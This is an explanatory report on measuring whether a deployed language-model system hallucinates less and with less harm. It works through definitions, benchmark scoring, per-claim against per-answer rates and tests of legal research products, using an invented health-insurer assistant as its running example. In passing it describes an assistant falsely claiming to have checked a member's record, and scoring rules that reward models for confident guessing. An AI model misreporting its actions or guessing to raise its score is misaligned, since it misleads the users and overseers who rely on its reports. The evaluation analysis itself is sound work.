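# Evidence that a deployed language model system hallucinates less often and with less harm

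## What is being claimed, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model is a program trained on text that writes a reply to the text it receives. Language models answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters, and their sentences read equally well whether or not they are true. Researchers and vendors call a model's statement a hallucination when it is false or when the model had no basis for it.

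Most people use a language model as part of a system, which can also include instructions, a search over documents, tools such as a database lookup, filters, and sometimes an employee who reads the reply before it goes out. An organisation about to launch such a system often says that it hallucinates less than whatever it replaces, and that its hallucinations do less harm. The first claim is about likelihood and the second is about impact, and one can be true when the other is false. A new version might make half as many mistakes, but the remaining ones might be about drug doses instead of opening hours. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and communications regulator, contrasts a poetry app, where a hallucination matters little, with a medical chatbot, where it could cause real harm.

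The full claim is that a given system, in a given use, produces fewer hallucinations per stated unit and causes less harm than a given baseline. The baseline may be the old version, a rival product or people doing the task.

Public announcements usually specify only part of the claim. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT, it reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). The baseline and unit are clear. But the company also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations already flagged for factual errors, so the size of the improvement depended on the questions. Neither figure covers products that a bank or hospital might build on the model, or the harm that errors would do there.

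For the whole claim to hold, seven things have to be true:

1. The definition of a hallucination is fixed in advance and is the same for the new system and the baseline.
2. The tests ran on the system as the organisation will deploy it.
3. The test cases represent the requests that users will really send.
4. The graders, whether people or language models, can reliably tell which outputs contain an error.
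5. The comparison with the baseline is sound, so that neither chance nor a change in what the system agrees to answer explains the difference.
6. The errors that remain are no more serious than the old ones.
7. Less harm reaches people, once one allows for the errors that someone catches and the ones that nobody acts on.

The claim about likelihood requires premises 1 to 5, and the claim about harm requires all seven. A model benchmark is a fixed and usually public set of questions for comparing models outside any product, and a score on one provides no evidence for most of these premises.

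In an invented example, a health insurer runs an assistant that answers 50,000 coverage questions a month, such as whether a plan pays for an MRI scan, what the member will owe, and whether the scan needs approval first. The assistant searches the insurer's plan documents, can look up a member's record, and hands some questions to staff. The insurer wants to replace the live version, A, with version B, which the product team says hallucinates less.

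### Defining a hallucination

A hallucination is something the system states as fact that is false, or that the source it should rely on does not support.

The definition joins two standards with different histories. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation judged a text against its source document, while those who study question answering mostly judge it against the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the now standard terms "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two standards conflict. A model is given a passage which says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is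 a fictional character with no real address. This reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage.

They propose that every evaluation state what it would otherwise assume: which reference source settles what is true, which part of that source the system can see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown. Without those choices, they argue, nobody can say what "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures. For the insurer, the reference could be the plan documents in force on the day of the question, the member's record and the log of what the assistant did, with the plan documents overriding anything the model learned in training.

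Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim, and leave out claims whose truth is unknown. The definition used here also counts unsupported claims when a system has a source it should rely on, because a member who reads about a three-month waiting period can't tell an invented one from a real one. This means some true statements are counted too. Contradicted and unsupported claims are therefore worth recording separately, so that a reader can recompute the rate either way.

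The words "states as fact" exclude abstentions, where the system declines to answer or says it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and treats errors as worse than abstentions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that hallucination should mean confident error only, since a reader who sees "I am not sure, but maybe" has a reason to check. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

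An evaluation should count hedged answers separately from confident ones. Combining them hides the improvement when a system stops guessing and starts admitting that it doesn't know. If hedged answers are ignored, a system could get a hallucination rate of zero by putting "may" in front of every claim.

Kim and colleagues' labelling would mislead the insurer in one way, though. They put each question to the model in a range of rewordings (about ten is enough, they find) and under varied instructions. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they label the question as uncertainty, not hallucination. If a member had used the original wording and received a flat, wrong answer, that answer would then not count as a hallucination. The rewordings do help with diagnosis, since an error that disappears when the question is reworded probably needs a different fix from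 one that persists. For evidence about deployment, however, the label has to describe the answer the user received.

Some definitions are broader, such as the one in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), which includes logically contradictory content. But if an answer states two contradictory things as fact, at least one of them is false, and this report's definition already covers it.

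An omission is different from a hallucination. Suppose version B correctly tells a member that the plan covers MRI scans but leaves out that the member needs approval first. Every statement is true, but the member may still have to pay for the scan. IMDA uses precision and completeness to measure the two errors separately. Hallucinations lower precision, which is the number of accurate claims in the output divided by the total number of claims in the output. Omissions lower completeness, which is the same number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer.

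Counting only hallucinations rewards a system for saying little. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of AI coding assistants, deducts points for both hallucinations and omissions, with a heavier penalty for hallucinations. The four models that hallucinated least did so in six or seven of 15 answers. Three of those four still had lower overall scores, and lost most of their points through omissions. Fifteen questions is a small test, but any insurer could accidentally trade fewer hallucinations for more omissions by instructing version B to be brief.

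### Hard cases

Definitions tend to look fine until graders meet real outputs. Five kinds of case cause most of the trouble.

Suppose the assistant mentions that an MRI scan uses no X-rays, which is true but appears in no plan document. If the insurer has told the assistant to rely on plan documents alone, the statement counts as a hallucination of the unsupported kind, even if it is harmless. Few graders will be happy to call it a hallucination, and they differ on what is common knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news story in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects green jackets, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament. Whether a reader sees a paraphrase or a new claim depends on how well they know golf. The paper introduces a separate label for sentences that follow from the document only with the help of outside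 knowledge, and graders who use it must cite a reliable external page.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) goes much further and defines a hallucination as any claim that the model's training data do not support. A correct claim counts as a hallucination if the data lacked it, and by the same wording, a falsehood learned from the data would not. This definition is reasonable for studying what a model has learned, but it is useless to an insurer, whose members want to know whether their plan will pay.

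Conversely, an assistant can summarize an outdated policy faithfully and still hallucinate. In January the copayment, the fixed fee a member pays per visit, rose from $20 to $40, but nobody removed the old document. The assistant finds it and reports $20. A test that compares the reply with the retrieved text will pass it, but the member owes $40, so the statement is false and counts as a hallucination. The model did its job and the fault lies in the document store, but the claim under examination is about the system, which includes the document store. Liu and colleagues want reference sources to be bounded, specific to the task and versioned. The version matters here because the reply has to be checked against the policy in force, even if the search returned an older one.

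A citation can be real and still fail to support the claim it is attached to. Suppose the assistant says that the plan covers hearing aids and cites section 7. The plan does cover them, but under section 9, while section 7 is about dental care. The claim about coverage is true, but the claim about where the plan says so is false and counts as a hallucination. An automatic check that section 7 exists would miss it. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with labelled errors, separates "citation mismatch" from "unsupported claim", presumably because the two errors have different remedies and readers find different things when they follow the reference.

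Inference is harder to classify, because a system that could only repeat its source would be of little help. Ding and colleagues accept a sentence as faithful if the document logically implies it, even if no passage states it. One of their documents reports that Eugene was awarded the 2021 world athletics championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had been for 2007. A summary that says this was "not the first time" is therefore faithful. A claim that is merely plausible does not pass. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three commercial tools up to 300 documents and asked them reporters' questions about the legal fight over TikTok. The tools seldom invented names or numbers, but they described an article as written for a general audience without any support in the text, and they presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact.

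Much the same distinction applies to the insurer's assistant. If the plan covers all outpatient imaging, the assistant may say that it covers an outpatient MRI, but not that the insurer will approve this member's MRI, because approval depends on other conditions.

Finally, a system can misreport its own actions. Suppose Version B tells a member that it has checked their record and that they have met their deductible, the amount a member pays before the insurance starts paying, but the log contains no lookup. The claim to have checked is a hallucination even if the member has met the deductible. Liu and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when a web agent tries to click a Submit button on a page whose only buttons are Confirm Payment and Cancel. They distinguish this from a planning error, in which the system has the facts right but picks a poor action. A grader who sees only the reply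 cannot catch a false tool report, so the reference should include the action log.

### One set of answers, several rates

The definition of hallucination changes the measured rate a great deal. Ding and colleagues had people label 2,044 sentences from summaries by a range of models. For GPT-5, 6% of the sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document. Another 16% fell in the "not sure" category, which across all models consisted mainly of sentences that needed outside knowledge. A lenient evaluator would therefore report a rate of 6% for these summaries, while one who counts anything the document doesn't support would report up to 22%.

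In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) varied both the definition of a hallucination and the unit in which hallucinations were counted. They tested systems that search a body of law before answering legal questions, and published four rates for each system. Two of the systems used the same model, GPT-5, but one searched by keyword and the other by meaning. Their rates on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, were as follows.

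| What counts as an error, and per what | Keyword search | Meaning-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims unsupported or contradicted | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Claims contradicted | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| Answers with at least one contradicted claim | 10.7% | 5.3% |

A vendor of the meaning-based system could truthfully report a hallucination rate anywhere from 1.5% to 36.2%, depending on the measure. Worse, the measure also changes which system ranks higher. Keyword search does better on three measures but worse on the fourth, where 16 of its answers contained a contradicted claim, compared with eight for the meaning-based system. This must be partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 17.9 claims, compared with 9.5 for the meaning-based system, so more of them could contain a contradicted claim even if a smaller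 share of the claims were contradicted.

The exact figures deserve some caution. In the French civil-law half of the study, several rates for contradicted claims are higher than the rates for unsupported and contradicted claims combined. This could not happen if the first count were a subset of the second, so the study evidently did not apply both definitions to the same set of labels. The dependence on the unit appears within each definition, so it does not rely on comparing the two.

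### Per claim or per answer

If a share *p* of claims is wrong, errors are independent, and an answer contains *n* claims, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 2% of claims wrong and 20 claims per answer, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The insurer would then have about 16,600 flawed answers a month out of 50,000, even though the system's makers could fairly describe it as 98% accurate. If each answer contained only five claims, the chance would fall to just under 10%, or about 4,800 flawed answers a month, with the same 2% of claims wrong.

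The assumption that errors occur independently is usually a poor one. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer makes 20 claims, there are 0.4 errors per answer on average. The share of answers containing an error would be 40% if no two errors shared an answer, but only 2% if errors came only in answers that were entirely wrong. Real systems fall somewhere between. In the GDPR test, 5.6% of claims were wrong at 9.5 claims per answer. Independence would put errors in about 42% of answers, and Das and colleagues counted 36%. Errors clustered more strongly in the newsroom tools that Hagar and colleagues tested, where 12 of 40 responses contained a hallucination and Gemini's flawed responses contained four each on average. The newsroom numbers are small and come from a single annotator, but they are reason enough to count flawed answers directly instead of deriving them from a claim rate.

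Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one claim. IMDA's guide splits a three-sentence message about returning headphones into five claims. If the message gives the wrong return deadline, the error rate is one in three when counted by sentence and one in five when counted by claim. Padding also lowers the rate per claim. If a 20-claim answer contains one error, adding 20 safe truisms reduces the rate from 5% to 2.5%, but the member still reads the same mistake.

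OpenAI's own figures show that the size of an improvement can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In a second-hand summary of OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, the blogger karozieminski reports that its individual claims were right about 23% more often than those of GPT-5.4, but that whole responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because the newer model made more claims in each one. An earlier OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers requests from real users, shows a larger improvement per response than per claim. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the share of wrong claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, a cut of about a quarter, while the share of responses with at least one major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a cut of 44%. The per-response measure leaves out minor errors, so the two measures differ in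 more than their unit. The newer model also made fewer correct claims per response, 5.9 against 6.8, so some of the per-response gain may come from making fewer claims.

Errors within an answer still need to be counted, because a single verdict on the whole answer can miss them. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared ratings of entire medical answers with judgements on their separate sections. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible average accuracy rating had at least one section judged to contain an error. The correlation between the overall rating and the frequency of flawed sections was only −0.39.

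For the insurer, the answer is the better main unit, because members act on whole answers and one wrong statement about approval can make an answer misleading. The hallucination rate per answer should be reported with the rate per claim, the average number of claims per answer, and the number of omissions. Comparing these four figures for versions A and B shows whether B became more accurate or only gave shorter answers.

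## What model benchmarks measure and what they leave out

The insurer's product team will probably begin with a benchmark score for the language model inside version B, because developers publish these scores for free at every launch. Most published hallucination rates come from tests that use short factual questions, document summaries or long answers, and these tests count different things.

### How the main benchmarks work

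SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of factual questions that each have one short correct answer. The model can give that answer, give a wrong one or decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 40%. OpenAI ran the test without web access, so the result depends on which facts the model retained from training and on whether it guesses or declines when it lacks one.

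*AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, works in much the same way. A language model generated the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering six domains that include health, law and software engineering. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and refusals do not change it.

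Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. To judge by its name, LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it probably does so well because it declines to answer most questions. Declining lowers the rate because Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the answers that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or missing. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, regardless of how often it has the right one.

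Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the list, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model got about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate by the company's formula would be around 57%, because the formula divides the wrong answers by the 21% of questions the model failed to get right.

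Summarisation benchmarks test something different because they give the model the facts. The best-known leaderboard belongs to Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it beside AA-Omniscience under factuality. Each model summarises a document using only that document, and a second model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, checks the summary against it. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail, and a single unsupported sentence is enough to fail a summary.

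Of the standard tests, Vectara's is the closest to what the insurer's assistant does, since both involve answering from documents. But Vectara's test gives the model the document, while the assistant has to find it. The test also checks the summary only against that document, so a summary that repeats last year's copayment from an outdated document would pass.

Tests of long answers usually take their questions from FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of people, places or concepts. When OpenAI used them, its o3 model listed the relevant factual claims in each answer. Another instance of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and omissions don't count.

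| Benchmark | Task | What counts against the model | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Wrong answers | All questions (the likeliest reading) |
| AA-Omniscience | Short factual questions | Wrong answers | Answers that were not correct |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summaries of a document | Summaries with unsupported content | All summaries |
| FActScore and LongFact | Long answers | False claims | All claims |

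The GPT-5 card does not define the denominator of its SimpleQA hallucination rate. OpenAI elsewhere sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained, which suggests the rate is a share of all questions. If so, the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. Its hallucination rate is then 26% of all questions, 54% of those it attempted, or 33% by Artificial Analysis's formula.

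### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

o4-mini got 24% of the SimpleQA questions right, so it scored slightly higher on accuracy than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. But it also got 75% wrong, almost three times as many as gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it hardly ever declined to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring of this sort is a large part of why hallucinations persist. They prove that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if every training document is accurate. A model can learn grammar from its patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so it must have seen the birthday often enough in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model at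 this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but an accuracy score gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero, so a model that guesses will wrongly rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits its limits. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric could still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

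Nor does document search remove the incentive, since a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains by guessing.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model what it is, and score as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

A model with probability *p* of being right then scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version gives the penalty as 2, which does not follow from its own formula.) A model with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 60% the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline, and at exactly 75% answering and declining have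 the same average score. Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary accuracy, and setting it to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the newer small model would score −56 per hundred SimpleQA questions and the older one −201. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero, beating both. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because nobody had told them about the penalty, and the proposal depends on telling them.

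The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the step from scoring to behaviour is less certain because it assumes that developers train towards these scores. The 2025 version supports that step by reasoning about incentives, not with an experiment, and OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Results on AA-Omniscience, whose net score penalises errors, are somewhat encouraging. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found all but three models more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best net score is now 67, on a version with the easy questions removed. But models have also learned a great deal in that year, and the net score can't separate the effect of penalising errors from the effect of greater knowledge.

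The AA-Omniscience penalty is also mild. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, the implied threshold is 50%, and a model gains by answering when it is 51% sure. Few insurers would want their assistant to tell a member that a plan covers a scan when it is only 51% sure. OpenAI's researchers say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. The insurer has only one application, so it could work out how much worse a wrong coverage answer is than passing the question to staff, and set *t* accordingly.

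### The same models on a quiz and on real requests

The GPT-5 card is several model generations out of date, but it is still useful because it reports results for four models on both a benchmark and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked the answers to those prompts for errors, and people agreed with 75% of its verdicts. The SimpleQA column comes from the card's table. The other two columns repeat the earlier figures for gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, from OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic, and add figures for gpt-5-thinking and o3.

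| Model | SimpleQA, no web: hallucination rate | ChatGPT prompts, with browsing: claims wrong | ChatGPT prompts, with browsing: answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

OpenAI presented gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Its hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 13% lower than o3's, which the system card calls a slight improvement. On ChatGPT prompts, its share of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. The SimpleQA result alone would have badly understated the improvement on ChatGPT prompts.

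Browsing can't be the whole explanation for why gpt-5-thinking makes fewer factual errors than o3, even though a model that can look things up can rely less on what it learned in training. OpenAI also ran the LongFact and FActScore questions with browsing switched off, and gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

A better explanation is probably that a model can choose which facts to include in a long answer but not on SimpleQA. Each SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, often an obscure one, and a model that doesn't know it can only guess or decline. In a long answer, a more careful model can also leave out a date it isn't sure of and write about something else. The newer model seldom declined on SimpleQA. If the rates are shares of all questions, it got one percentage point more right than o3 and declined about 5%, while o3 declined almost none.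 Most of its small improvement therefore came from declining.

The units also differ. Easy claims lower the error rate per claim in a long answer, and SimpleQA has few easy claims. Shorter answers explain little of the improvement on ChatGPT prompts. On average, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer, compared with 7.7 for o3, but it made about two-thirds fewer wrong claims.

The benchmark also ranked the models in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, o3 and gpt-5-main had almost the same hallucination rate, but o3 was more accurate, at 54% against 46%, so a buyer would reasonably have picked o3. On ChatGPT prompts, however, o3 was nearly twice as likely as gpt-5-main to give an answer with a major error, and it did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o.

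The ChatGPT figures are the better guide to ChatGPT, but not obviously to the insurer's assistant, whose users ask about deductibles and whose answers should come from plan documents rather than the open web. The assistant's improvement from one model to the next could be larger or smaller than either figure, or negative.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores are averages over single attempts, but an insurer cares whether the system gives the right answer to each of the thousands of members who will ask the same question in their own words.

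*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, the paper calculates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four versions four times.

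The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 on whole families.

Some of that drop is expected, because a family gives a model 16 chances to fail instead of one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its 97.8% on single attempts would have produced only about 70% on whole families. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question will expose an unreliable answer, but finding a consistent error requires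 checking the answer against the truth.

A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in the same family. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed only one of the four questions and solved the other three on every attempt. If an insurer asks version B once whether the plan covers an MRI and gets the right answer, that is limited evidence that version B will also answer correctly when a member asks whether they'd have to pay for a knee scan.

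The scores in *Humanity's First Exam* don't transfer to the insurer. The benchmark tests reliability in general, not hallucination, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. The top nine models did better on text, getting between 83% and 97% of the text-only families entirely right. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on easy questions picked at random. People made mistakes too. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had removed the questions that people found hard.

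### Questions the model has seen before

Public benchmarks are also prone to contamination. Their questions and answers are on the web, and models are trained on web text, so a model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched online for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained the correct answer and a good part of the question's wording. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions to refer to their subjects indirectly. Average accuracy across six models was 7.0 percentage points lower on the rewritten questions than on the originals.

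Rewriting the questions plausibly lowers accuracy, but the size of the reported drop is doubtful. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing among four options would get about 25%, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The averages by subject imply a larger drop than the averages by model, although both come from the same answers. Some of the drop may also be because the rewritten questions are harder to understand.

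Keeping some questions private helps test whether publishing the others has inflated scores. Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1, and the average difference was 0.2 points on a scale of 200. Publication therefore does not seem to have inflated scores on that test. Kelly and colleagues have also withheld about 80% of their questions.

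A subtler form of the problem remains even when the exact question is new. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. Health plans often differ in details like these. If most plans require approval for an MRI but this one doesn't, a model that has read about hundreds of other plans may well describe the usual rule, and a general knowledge test would give it credit for knowing that rule.

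### What a benchmark score is good for

Benchmarks are still useful. They cost little to run, and anyone with access to a model can rerun the public ones. They test every model on the same questions with the same definition of an error, which most vendors' comparisons don't do. A benchmark can also show whether a model tends to give a wrong answer or decline when it can't answer a question. This matters in any product, and the insurer should know it before choosing a model. The insurer may have time to properly test only about three of the dozens of models on the market, and published scores are a sensible way to choose which ones.

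A model that hallucinates less on a benchmark won't necessarily make our system hallucinate less, or do less harm, when our members use it. In the GPT-5 results, which compare only one company's models on two of its own tests, both the size of an improvement and the order of the models differed between the tests.

Benchmarks also weight each kind of question by how many the test's makers happened to include. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can hide in a test of harmful requests. Claude 3 Haiku complied with 2.2% of the self-harm prompts and 4.9% of the hateful ones. In real chat logs, however, hateful requests are almost three times as common as self-harm requests, so the model would comply with about six hateful requests for every one about self-harm. An insurer's members might ask about MRI approval a hundred times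 as often as about hearing aids, and no public test has that mix.

Most benchmarks don't measure how much harm an error causes. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and just 36 distinguished between levels of severity. The hallucination benchmarks described here don't measure severity either. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, for example, score a wrong date for a minor battle the same as a wrong drug dose.

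## Testing the whole system

The parts of a system around the model can cause or prevent errors. The testing company Resaro found that the same model, placed in different systems, could pass or fail hallucination tests depending on the structure of the prompt and the subject matter (*Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*). The insurer therefore has to test version B with its plan documents, instructions and tools in place.

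### How each part adds or removes hallucinations

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches documents for relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. This prevents many hallucinations because the model no longer has to remember the deductible of a plan that it may never have seen in training. But if the search returns a passage about a different plan, the model may repeat it and cite a real document for a wrong answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that a model may also follow its training instead of the retrieved passage when the right rule is an exception, because it has read far more text about the general rule.

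The instructions matter too. "Answer only from the plan documents" discourages invention, while "always give a complete answer" encourages guessing.

When a tool such as a record lookup works, the model can report a fact instead of guessing. When the lookup fails, the model may make up a plausible answer, such as the amount of an insurance deductible.

Some systems also route questions between models, so a system's error rate can change even when the models don't. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router in ChatGPT sent each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. In the earlier figures, 11.6% of the fast model's answers and 4.8% of the reasoning model's had a major error. If those rates held regardless of which requests the router sent to each model, sending 80% of requests to the fast model would give an overall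 rate of 10.2%, and sending half would give 8.2%.

Output filters check a draft before the user sees it. They can delete an unsupported sentence, but also a warning that a scan needs approval. Other checks leave the text unchanged and alert the reader. GPT-Legal, which summarises Singapore court judgments, highlights paragraphs with weak support in the source and flags names that the source doesn't contain.

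Finally, the system needs rules for when to decline a question or pass it to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, which ask questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. Presumably the second better indicated which of its answers to doubt. Testing the models alone would have missed this difference, which could affect how many staff the insurer needs.

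### What happened when researchers tested finished legal products

Legal research tools are a good test of how much document search helps, because their vendors made strong claims for it. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that document search "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

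Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so they could not select questions they had seen the products fail. They ran Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and plain GPT-4 over the following month, and Westlaw's tool in late May.

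They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or was "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with 85.4% of the labels on a sample of 48.

Researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it named a case that a different judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case was real.

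| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

The last column follows from the other three. (The bottom row adds up to 98%, apparently because the paper rounds some figures down. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, puts Westlaw's rate at over 34%.)

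GPT-4 with no documents to search hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to a chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, so the system around the model may have cut the rate by about a quarter, which is useful but far from "nearly zero". Ask Practical Law AI's rate was as low as Lexis+ AI's, at 17%, only because it left so many questions without a full answer. When they responded, neither of the Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI, was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

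These comparisons are open to fair objections. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so many of the questions asked for material it didn't have. That explains its incomplete answers but not its false ones, since it could have declined those questions too. The researchers also designed the questions to probe known weaknesses, so the rates don't estimate what a working lawyer would see. They told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its hallucination rate and made the products look better by comparison. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes.

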